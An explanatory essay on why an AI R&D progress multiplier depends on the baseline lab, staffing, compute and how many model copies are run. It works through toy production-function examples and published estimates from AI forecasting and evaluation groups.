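# Why an AI R&D progress multiplier is not a fixed property of a model

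## What the multiplier measures

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write and debug code, launch and monitor experiments, and help interpret the results. An AI R&D progress multiplier (M) is the rate of AI software progress with this help divided by the rate the same effort would produce without it. An M of 1 means the help makes no difference, while an M of 2 means a lab makes as much software progress in one year as it would in two years without AI help.

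The definition used here comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of several supporting forecasts published with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI development that appeared in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* compares two versions of the leading AI company. The first uses AI to speed up its research as normal, while the second can't use post-2024 models and is assumed to have a projected human workforce. Neither version may add much training compute. The multiplier, M, is the number of weeks the second version would need to match one week of the first version's work. If it would need five weeks, M is 5.

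Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Researchers usually express that fall as a factor per year, so a multiplier of M raises the yearly factor to the power M. Suppose the compute needed drops to a third every year without AI help. With M = 2, it drops to a ninth, because a year's worth of gains arrives every six months.

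Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier accounts for the drag from limited compute, but not for diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, though people tend to assume it does. A lab that holds M = 5 for a year discovers what humans alone would have discovered in five years, and the fifth of those years may well yield less than the first. The definition also fails if AI systems make discoveries that unaided humans would never have made, because then no finite N exists. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle that case.

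AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) gives a multiplier of 5 for a "superhuman coder", 25 for a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. The multiplier for a superhuman coder does not describe the model alone, because the milestone's definition includes the number of copies and the compute used to run them. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The multipliers are guesses, as the authors say, and the group's newer *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts smaller speed-ups before AI fully automates coding.

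### Four things called a speed-up

Someone who says that AI makes a lab "4x faster" could mean any of four quantities, and they differ by a lot.

The narrowest measure is coding uplift, the speed-up in software engineering work alone. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for engineers at the leading AI companies was 2x. The amount of code produced is a different measure, because it also depends on how many hours people spend coding. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated what speed-up per hour of coding this could imply. It is 8x if researchers still spend half their time on code, about 23x if they have moved most of their hours to other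 work and spend only 17% of their time coding, and 4.8x if coding has become so rewarding that it now fills 83% of their time.

The labour multiplier is wider. It is effective research labour with AI divided by effective research labour without it, and it covers everything researchers do, including choosing experiments, reading results and sitting in meetings. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest version of his calculation the labour multiplier is then the square root of the increase in code, so 8x becomes about 2.8x. He lowers this to a central estimate of about 2.5x, having also looked at cases where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters. (He notes that others at METR disagree with him.)

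Even a multiplier for labour alone can measure several different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes making everyone at the company work X times faster from making the company X times larger, and argues that the larger company gains much less. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives far higher multipliers, because people shift towards tasks that AI is good at. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6x when measured by the increase in working speed that would be as useful as the AI tools, and at perhaps 3x to 20x when measured by how much longer the current work would take without them. METR (2026) tried to distinguish these measures in a survey by asking separately about the "value" and the "speed" that AI adds.

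M measures software progress, and labour is only one input to it because experiments also take chips and time. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is that the rate of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, Kwa's 2.8x labour multiplier gives a 1.77x multiplier on software progress. So a company can merge 8 times as much code while its research runs less than twice as fast.

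Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman coder shows an even steeper drop. They suppose that coding gets about 100 times faster, and estimate that research gets 5 times faster. Waiting for experiments, arguing about results and deciding what to try next all take about as long as before. They reach the 5x by multiplying a series of guesses: 1.5x to 3x from concentrating the company's compute on its most important project, 1.2x to 2x from running smaller experiments, another 1.2x to 2x from wasting fewer runs, 1.1x to 1.5x from more elaborate experiments, and a small penalty because the AI coders are all copies of each other and share blind spots. The product is 5.8x, which they lower to 5x. The 100x coding speedup is not one of the factors, and every gain comes from using abundant coding labour to get more out of the same chips.

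Overall progress is the broadest of the four. It also includes the gains from using more training compute, and it is what an outsider sees when a new model comes out.

### From software progress to overall progress

Suppose that training compute grows at its own pace whether or not AI helps the researchers. AI help then speeds up only the software part of progress. If software accounts for a share s of overall progress without AI help, then

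overall speed-up = s × M + (1 − s)

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about half of current progress comes from training compute, so s = 0.5. Doubling the rate of software progress then makes overall progress 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, software progress has to be 3 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use this relation in reverse, to estimate software progress from overall progress. In an earlier survey, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies had estimated how much faster overall progress would go if their company had 30 AI copies of each employee working at 30 times human speed. The logarithmic mean of their answers was about 5x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled to get a figure for software. Doubling approximates the software figure well when the multiplier is large. For an overall speed-up of 5x, it gives 10x, and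 the exact answer is 9x. The approximation is poor for small multipliers, since an overall speed-up of 1.5x corresponds to 2x software progress but doubling gives 3x.

Software's share of AI progress may not be one half. Redwood Research prefers two thirds, which lowers the M needed to double overall progress to 2.5. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests perhaps 60% or 80%. The share can also be estimated from growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates in which training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, while algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times a year for pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) or 10 times a year for the whole development process. Growth factors multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, software's share is about 42% with the low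 efficiency estimate and 60% with the high one, and doubling overall progress needs an M between 2.7 and 3.4.

There may also be no clean split between software and compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software improved as compute grew throughout the period the estimates cover, so some apparent software gains may have been possible only with more compute. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improves performance a great deal at high training compute but relatively little at low compute. An even split is convenient for worked examples, but anyone converting a real claim should state the split they used.

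Redwood Research guessed that in April 2026 AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic by about 1.75x and research labour as a whole by about 1.55x, though it described these guesses as low in both confidence and precision. Applying its exponent of 0.55 to the 1.55x figure gives a speed-up of roughly 1.27x in software progress. Redwood attributes two-thirds of overall progress to software, so the overall speed-up is about 1.18x.

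### A toy model

To see how far some change in a lab's circumstances moves M, it helps to have a formula that anyone can work by hand:

R = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)/E)

R is the lab's research output per unit of time, used here to represent its rate of software progress. L is effective research labour, the sum of human and AI labour, measured in units of what the human staff supply on their own. E is experiment compute, the compute spent on research experiments rather than final training runs or serving models, measured in units of the lab's normal supply. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much R depends on labour as opposed to compute when L and E both equal 1.

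The formula can be read as the time needed to finish a fixed piece of research. People's work takes a fraction a of that time, and running experiments takes the rest. Doubling the labour halves the time spent on people's work and leaves the time spent on experiments unchanged.

This is a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function with an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity describes how easily one input can replace another. At 0.5, if compute became 10% more expensive relative to labour, a lab minimising its costs would raise its ratio of labour to compute by about 5%. Kwa illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and butter and margarine, which easily replace each other. When the elasticity is below 1, as it is here, the scarcer input limits progress.

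For a base case, set a = 0.5 and E = 1. The humans supply L = 1 and the AI systems add 3.

- Without AI: R = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/1) = 1
- With AI: R = 1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/1) = 1 / 0.625 = 1.6

Labour has gone up fourfold and M is 1.6. With half of overall progress coming from training compute, the overall speed-up is 1.3x. The coding figure depends on where the extra labour came from. If all of it came from faster coding, and coding used to take half of the researchers' time, Kwa's square-root rule implies a coding uplift of 16x. One imaginary lab, on one day, could therefore truthfully report any of these:

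| Quantity | Base case |
|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 16x |
| Labour multiplier | 4x |
| Software progress (M) | 1.6x |
| Overall progress | 1.3x |

The model is illustrative, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from data. The closest published model is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which also combines research labour and compute in a CES function and tries to estimate the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive. They doubt that anyone yet knows the function's form, since it depends on poorly understood differences between human and AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which the compute input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. In that version, a lab whose frontier models grow needs more research compute to run the same number of experiments.

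M depends a good deal on the elasticity. Redwood Research leans towards a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. With equal weights on labour and compute, fourfold labour would give M = 2 under Cobb-Douglas, compared with 1.6 in the toy model. Hundredfold labour would give 10 under Cobb-Douglas but only 1.98 in the toy model, where M cannot exceed 2 while a = 0.5 and experiment compute stays at 1.

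Kokotajlo and Lifland would object to that ceiling. The ceiling is a form of Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps one cannot speed up limit the speed of the whole process, and they think people misapply the rule to AI research. An AI with much better research taste (skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them) could more than double the pace without making any experiment run faster, because the lab would run better experiments. In the toy model, better taste acts more like extra E than extra L. Their objection is a good reason not to read the ceiling of 2 as a prediction.

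A smaller simplification has the opposite effect. The toy model assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to research output, whereas *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that twice the output produces less than twice the progress. Including this duplication would lower the 1.6.

### What else is in the ratio

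M is a ratio of two lab outputs. The denominator is the output of a lab that does not use the model, so the model's abilities affect only the numerator, through the 3 units of labour that the AI adds. Those 3 units also depend on how much the lab runs the model and what it has the model do. A quoted multiplier therefore depends on the lab as well as the model.

M depends on five other conditions: the baseline for the comparison, the number of copies running and how long each one thinks, the compute left for experiments, how well the lab has integrated the model into its work, and the lab's research agenda. Any of these can change M even if the model's weights stay the same.

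## Which baseline the speed-up is measured against

Nobody can observe the denominator of M, which is the rate of progress without AI. There is no otherwise identical lab without AI to compare with the real one, so anyone who states a multiplier has to imagine one. They must decide which AI systems the imagined lab lacks, who works there, how much compute it has and whether it may organise its work differently. People who agree about everything the real lab does can still disagree about M because they imagined different labs.

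### Which AI systems the baseline lab gives up

The obvious baseline is a lab with no AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude only systems from after 2024. An engineer praising a new release may have in mind a lab that lacks only that release and uses the previous model instead.

These baselines give quite different results in the toy model. In the base case, humans supply 1 unit of labour, AI adds 3, and experiment compute is 1, so output is 1.6. Suppose models from 2024 and earlier would have added 0.2 units of labour, and the lab's previous model 2 units.

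| What the baseline lab gives up | Its labour | Its output | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| AI from after 2024 | 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Only the newest model | 3 | 1.50 | 1.07 |

The newest model appears to add almost no value in the last row because the previous model had already relieved most of the labour shortage. On the same day, a lab could truthfully report that its newest model speeds up its research by 7% and that AI speeds it up by 60%.

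An advantage of a recent cut-off is that researchers remember how they worked in 2024 better than how they worked before language models were useful. But many readers will assume that a speed-up from AI is measured against using no AI at all, so anyone quoting the figure should also give the cut-off.

Even the strictest baseline has to include some models, because AI companies need them to experiment on. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow AI only a "static role" in the baseline lab. Researchers there may run experiments on AI systems, generate training data with them, or distil a large model into a smaller one, but they may not use AI to improve the training process or to come up with, rank or carry out experiments. The rule is meant to count only gains in the kind of work that human researchers do now.

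It isn't always easy to distinguish a static role from research. A model that writes a million practice problems from a fixed recipe plays a static role. If it also revises the recipe after seeing which problems helped, it is doing research. A stronger model may also write better problems from the same recipe, and if both labs can use it for that, the gain cancels out of M.

### Who works there

AI 2027 centres on a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's multiplier against a lab with the staff and compute they project for OpenBrain from past growth, assuming nobody has automated any research. To find a rival's multiplier, they imagine that lab using the rival's latest AI and compare it with the same lab without AI. If the exercise calls for new researchers, they assume those researchers get time to adapt to the company and its AI.

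M is therefore measured against the staff a company would have had without AI, which may differ from the staff it actually employs. Suppose OpenBrain's staff would have grown from 1 unit to 1.5 on trend, but the company stopped hiring because AI was doing so much of the work. The baseline lab still has 1.5 units of staff and an output of 1.2. Adding 3 units of AI labour raises its output to 1.64, so M is 1.36. Comparing the real company with the same 1 unit of staff without AI would instead give 1.6.

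Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a company with people it never hired because, as they explain in a footnote, M becomes very sensitive to the number and quality of the human researchers in the baseline once AI does most of the research. If each company served as its own baseline, a company's multiplier would rise sharply when it let go of researchers it no longer needed, even if the AI hadn't changed.

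### How dismissing staff raises the multiplier

If the lab in the base case, where M is 1.6, dismisses half its researchers, human labour falls from 1 to 0.5, while AI labour stays at 3 and experiment compute at 1.

- With AI: R = 1 / (0.5/3.5 + 0.5/1) = 1.56
- Without AI, with the remaining staff: R = 1 / (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/1) = 0.67
- M = 1.56 / 0.67 = 2.33

The lab gets slightly less research done than before, and its multiplier has risen by almost half. Hiring has the opposite effect. A lab that doubles its human staff does more research and reports a lower M:

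| Human labour | Output with AI | Output without AI | M against own staff | M in a reference lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 0.18 | 8.32 | 1.60 |

The reference lab in the last column always has 1 unit of human labour, whoever the company employs. If a company dismissed everyone, its multiplier measured against its own staff would be infinite, because that baseline would produce nothing.

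The example assumes that the AI works just as well with fewer people to direct it, which is doubtful for current systems. If AI labour instead fell by half along with the staff, to 1.5 units, output would drop to 1.33, a serious loss, but M would still rise to 2.

Dismissals matter much less while AI contributes little. If AI added only 0.2 units, halving the staff would raise M from 1.09 to 1.24. The problem therefore grows as the AI improves and is worst for the large multipliers that forecasters most want to compare. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to use large amounts of compute better than people do, so an influx of compute can also raise a company's own multiplier.

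The same difficulty affects definitions of AI milestones. The number of agents required for a superhuman coder depends on how many human researchers the company has, so a company could meet the condition by employing fewer researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland prevent this by using a projected number of researchers that ignores automation.

The AI Futures Project now forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Taken literally, whether an AI meets this definition also depends on how many engineers the company still employs. A company that has already dismissed half its engineers would lose less by dismissing the rest, so a weaker AI would meet the definition.

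### A reference lab or the company's own

Measuring the speed-up against a reference lab solves the dismissal problem, because layoffs can't raise the multiplier M. Two companies that use the same AI in the same way also get the same multiplier, even if one employs ten times as many people.

But the lab may not resemble any real one, and Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that fixing the conditions makes M less relevant to any particular situation. They say they are unsure what is best and call their rule the least bad solution they have found. M also can't be measured directly, because nobody can install a rival's AI at OpenBrain and observe the result. The numerator is therefore hypothetical, like the denominator, and both rest on staffing and compute projections made in 2025.

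A multiplier measured against a company's own baseline at least has a real numerator, the company's actual pace. The 2.33 in the dismissal example also correctly measures how much slower this lab, with its current staff, would go without its AI. A lab with half the staff does depend more on its AI. The 2.33 is the right figure for estimating what an outage would do to the company or for explaining how fast it is moving. It misleads only when people treat it as a measure of the AI, or treat a series of such figures as a record of the AI improving.

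I think the reference lab, even an unrealistic one, is clearly the better baseline for comparing AI systems. A company can also report its own multiplier along with its human staff and compute, which lets others redo the calculation.

A company's own past can also serve as the baseline. Anthropic compared the code its contributors merged in 2026 with the 2021–2024 average. Layoffs can't shrink a past baseline, and counting code per contributor adjusts for headcount, but the mix of contributors can still change. Kwa explains that Anthropic counted anyone who had written code in the previous twelve months. Salespeople who started coding with AI would probably lower the average, while occasional coders who stopped would raise it. Kwa doubts that this matters much, but his colleague Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought the choice of population was a more serious problem than Kwa allowed.

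Past progress can serve as a baseline for a whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put it at 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Progress would then be three times as fast as before, but M needn't be 3, because staff and compute also grow. In the toy model, a lab that doubles both its human staff and its experiment compute doubles its output without any AI.

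### Whether the lab may reorganise

A team that lost its AI tools would drop the jobs that were worth doing only because they took little effort with AI. Whether the baseline lab is allowed to drop them too can change the labour multiplier, and therefore M, by more than the choice of AI systems does.

Imagine a researcher who, without AI, spends a five-day week writing code for experiments. AI lets her write it twice as fast. She now spends four days on experiment code, which would have taken her eight days by hand, and one day building an interactive dashboard for the results, which would have taken her twenty. The dashboard is nice to have, and about as useful as three days' worth of handwritten experiment code. There are three ways to work out her speed-up:

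- On her old job list, AI makes her 2x as fast.
- To produce equally valuable work without AI she would need 8 + 3 = 11 days, which makes the speed-up 2.2x.
- To get through her new job list without AI she would need 8 + 20 = 28 days, which makes it 5.6x.

METR (2026), in a piece on how AI changes which tasks people do, argues that the three measures always come in this order. The old list misses what people gain by switching to work that AI has sped up. The new list puts the person without AI at a disadvantage, because she has to do tasks she would never have chosen. The same pattern appears in price indices, where the result depends on whether one uses last year's shopping basket or this year's. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out the argument in *Formal Uplift*, using a model of someone dividing a fixed amount of time among tasks. They use "Cadillac tasks" for cases like the dashboard,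 where the speed-up on the new list is far greater than the gain in value.

The middle figure is closest to what is needed for M, because M compares how long two labs take to make the same progress, whatever jobs they do. So the baseline lab should be free to choose its own work.

The multiplier, M, also depends on how long the baseline lab has had to adjust to working without AI. A lab that lost its AI overnight might have too few engineers and a lot of code that nobody had read. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline seems to describe a lab that never came to rely on AI, because its staff follow the trend from before automation. A lab that had just lost its AI would make slower progress, at least for a while, so using it as the baseline would produce a higher M.

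### Why the lab without AI gets harder to picture

The best way to learn what people do without AI is to take it away from some of them at random. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, and found that those using AI took about 20% longer. It began a larger one in August 2025. METR (2026) reported the following February that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who refuse are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial will underestimate the speed-up. METR considers the results unreliable for this reason. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of METR's estimates, as roughly a lower bound on coding uplift.

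Such trials also cost more as people would have to do more work by hand. METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. But the method includes tasks that people chose because they had AI, so it produces figures like the 5.6x above.

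Asking people takes even less effort, but it isn't clear that they can picture working without AI. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, what fraction of the value they would have produced without it, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The first two questions should imply the same multiplier, but the answers differed by a meaningful amount. METR expected the copies question to give higher numbers, because dividing work among several people adds overhead, but did not clearly find this. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, whereas the median reported speed-up on tasks was 3x.

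As one remedy, METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that they have something at stake when they say how much keeping it is worth to them. The median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of a month's salary. Taking AI away would at least make the question concrete, though a month is too short for a lab to reorganize to work without it.

While AI helped only a little, forecasters could treat the current pace of progress as the pace of humans alone. The AI Futures Project's model did so until August 2026, when the group dropped the assumption as "increasingly false". The model estimates how much capability each gain in software and compute adds. If today's progress is attributed to humans alone, the model underestimates how fast those gains are arriving and so overestimates how much capability each one adds. Applying the AI speed-up to that overestimate makes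 the forecasts too early.

There is very little evidence for estimating the baseline further ahead. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone, with no additional training compute, would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence. Their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. I don't see how anyone could estimate this much better, since the research may be far beyond human ability.

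Some of the progress may be beyond the baseline researchers altogether, in which case the multiplier M has no finite value. In AI 2027, M reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading such a number as 1,000 in some fields, much more in others and infinite in the rest, which "averages out" to a million. An ordinary average that includes an infinite value is itself infinite, so the million here means "enormous" and is not a figure one could calculate.

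### When ideas get harder to find

Kokotajlo and Lifland leave diminishing returns out of M partly to keep them separate from the effect of AI in their forecast. They also found that the obvious ways of including them depend too much on choices such as whether to take the logarithm of the progress measure.

The multiplier depends on whether progress is measured in logarithms. Suppose a lab would make its algorithms 3 times as efficient in a year without AI, and 9 times as efficient with it. On a logarithmic scale, the lab makes twice as much progress with AI. On a linear scale it makes four times as much, because efficiency rises by 8 times its starting level instead of 2.

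They allow for ideas getting harder to find when they estimate how long humans alone would take. They assume that about 10 years' worth of research has gone into AI by the time it matches the company's median researcher, and that humans would need 5 more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. The total stock of research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, is by definition twice as big a step, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75 years. That would take humans about 19 more years. If ideas didn't get harder to find, it would take only 10, twice the previous 5.

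M then converts the 19 years into calendar time. M rises from 25 to 250 over this period, and the simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. If M also fell as ideas got harder, the forecast would count the same effect twice.

Another weakness of using a company's past as its baseline is that the lab had easier discoveries to make in 2021 than it would have today without AI. If the company has the same staff and compute as in 2021 and its software is improving no faster than it did then, its M may still be well above 1, because progress would have slowed without AI.

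## How many copies run, and how long each one thinks

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and it does no research until a company runs it on chips. The company can use those chips to run more copies at once, make each copy faster, or let each copy think longer before it acts. These choices don't change the weights, but they can greatly change the amount of research the model does, and M changes with that amount.

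OpenAI offers all three options for GPT-5.6, which it launched in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says its "max" setting gives the model extra time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. The "ultra" setting lets the model start sub-agents and divide the work among them. OpenAI also plans to run the model at 750 tokens (word fragments) per second on chips from Cerebras, with limited capacity at first, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the flagship version scored 88.8 working alone and 91.9 in ultra mode (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*), so the sub-agents eliminated just over a quarter of the failures.

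More copies, faster copies and longer thinking all compete for the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that AI 2027's OpenBrain will have computing power equal to 10 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in 2027. With 5% of that, they think it could run 200,000 automated researchers at about 400 tokens per second each. A small stock of specialised chips might run a smaller group at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

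AI 2027 treats the 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans. If the total amount of work is the same, each copy works 7.5 times as fast as the best humans, and four copies count as much as one of those agents. This makes labour easy to count, but it assumes that copies and speed are interchangeable.

### The number of copies is part of the milestone

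AI 2027's "superhuman coder" must code as well as the best human, with 30 agents per researcher working at 30 times human speed on at most 5% of the compute. People usually mention only the first condition. Speed here means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that writes at only 10 times human pace could still qualify if it makes fewer false starts. The agents must also be versatile enough to match other top coders with different specialities.

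Whether a model meets this definition depends on the company's chips as well as the model's weights. The 50,000 fast agents in the projection would be enough for a company with up to about 1,700 researchers. With a tenth of the compute, the company could run only 5,000 such agents from the same weights, enough for about 170 researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore have a superhuman coder with the full compute but not with a tenth of it.

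The 5x multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate for a superhuman coder therefore assumes a deployment with enough copies running fast enough. The same conditions on speed and copies apply to the "superhuman AI researcher" and the "superintelligent AI researcher". This makes sense for a forecast, since a brilliant model that a company can barely afford to run won't change the pace of research much. But it also means that a new model doesn't have a 5x multiplier just because it codes as well as the best engineer.

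Real deployments in 2026 were far smaller. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 "agent-workdays" (each eight hours of continuous work by one agent) for every human workday, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The Russian technology site ixbt, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported a later figure of 5.7 per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about two agents running around the clock, whereas the superhuman coder needs 30 per researcher, all much faster. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

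Usage also varies widely within the company. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). So some researchers direct roughly ten times as much AI as the typical colleague. The median had been just over $600 in mid-August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Some of the growth since then may be due to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but a new model can't explain a tenfold gap between colleagues in the same month.

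### How the estimate for a superhuman AI researcher adds up

Kokotajlo and Lifland have three ways of estimating the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher. The most informative one starts with the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 |
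| Everyone is as good as the company's best | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| The workers are mostly copies of each other | about 0.5 | 26 |

Working 30 times as fast gives only 7x because the compute doesn't grow, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much of it per hour of their own time. (The size of this penalty comes from small surveys about how researchers would cope with less compute.)

The 3x estimate for extra workers came from brainstorming what they might do, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 6x. These workers could watch every experiment and stop it as soon as running another would be more useful, put far more thought into designing each one, and argue about the results at length. They could also pursue work that needs few expensive experiments, such as machine learning theory or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

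The figure for quality comes from eight friends of the authors who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The authors asked them how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x. A real company already has some of its best people, so the authors took the square root of 6.25, which halves the gain on a multiplicative scale and gives 2.5x.

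The penalty for identical workers is described as a wild guess, between 0.25 and 0.95. Reducing 52.5 to 26 requires a central value of about 0.5.

Most of the 26x therefore comes from running a lot of AI very fast. By these figures, a model as good as the company's average researcher would still give about 10x if the company ran it at this scale. A model as good as the very best researcher would give only about 1.2x if the company replaced each employee with one copy working at human speed. These calculations are rough, since the penalty for identical workers might change with their number, and a more efficient model makes many fast copies cheaper to run. But the amount of AI matters much more here than the gap between an average researcher and an excellent one.

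The other two methods give 24 and 417. To get 24, Kokotajlo and Lifland take the software speed-up of about 10x that they drew from the survey of five lab employees and multiply it by the same 2.5 for quality. To get 417, they extend the list of speed-ups behind the superhuman coder's 5x, including 2x to 8x for the better research taste that running many copies might bring. 417 feels too high to them, and they settle on 25 partly because the two lower estimates agree so well.

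The agreement between the 24 and the 26 is weak evidence, because both methods use the same 2.5 and only the 26 includes a penalty for identical workers. The survey asked about copies of every employee, who differ from one another, but superhuman AI researchers would mostly be copies of one model. Applying the same penalty to the 24 would halve it to about 12.

### Why speed is worth more than copies

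In the estimate above, 30 times the speed is worth 7x and 30 times the workers only 3x. The order of the steps exaggerates the difference, because the extra workers join a lab where everyone is already 30 times as fast and short of compute. But speed would probably be worth more in any order, because some work has to happen in sequence.

Suppose a project takes one researcher 30 days. For 10 of those days, each step depends on the result of the one before, and the other 20 days' work can be divided freely. An AI that works 30 times as fast finishes the whole project in 1 day, a 30-fold speedup. Thirty AIs at human speed have the same total capacity, but they finish the divisible part in two thirds of a day and still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.7 days, a 2.8-fold speedup.

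Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research is harder to divide than production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a second research team may rediscover what the first team found, and a duplicate discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

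Experiments limit this division because they have what Trammell calls serial depth. Some computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last.

Coordination also limits how much extra copies help. A million AI researchers need a million separate plans and have to learn from each other's results. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their mistakes overlap. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

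AI researchers have some advantages over human ones. New copies start with the same knowledge, need no onboarding, and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also thinks companies may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently. But today's copies are much less varied than people, which he considers a severe limitation.

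Economic models of research usually allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers. Trammell argues that there is also a limit to how many researchers a lab's tools can divide work among and coordinate at any given time, and that researchers beyond this limit add nothing until the tools improve. He gives Anthropic's "agent teams", software for coordinating many agents, as an example of raising the limit. A lab that adopts such software can get a higher M from the same weights and chips.

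Nobody has measured where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes finding it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far they get in a fixed time. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to assume that 200,000 copies at 7.5 times human speed would get less done than 50,000 at 30 times.

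### What longer thinking buys

A company can also keep the number of copies fixed and let each one reason for longer. The best evidence on how much this helps research comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark that tested 20 models on how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. These skills are part of research taste, but the benchmark doesn't test another part, which is choosing what problem to work on.

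TasteVal has eight tasks, covering work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't gain an advantage by being a better programmer. The Researcher keeps proposing experiments until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same Coder and budgets, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

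The main score is a "compute multiplier". If the best human needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end at the same result, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the final result of the weaker run and check how soon the stronger run reached it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

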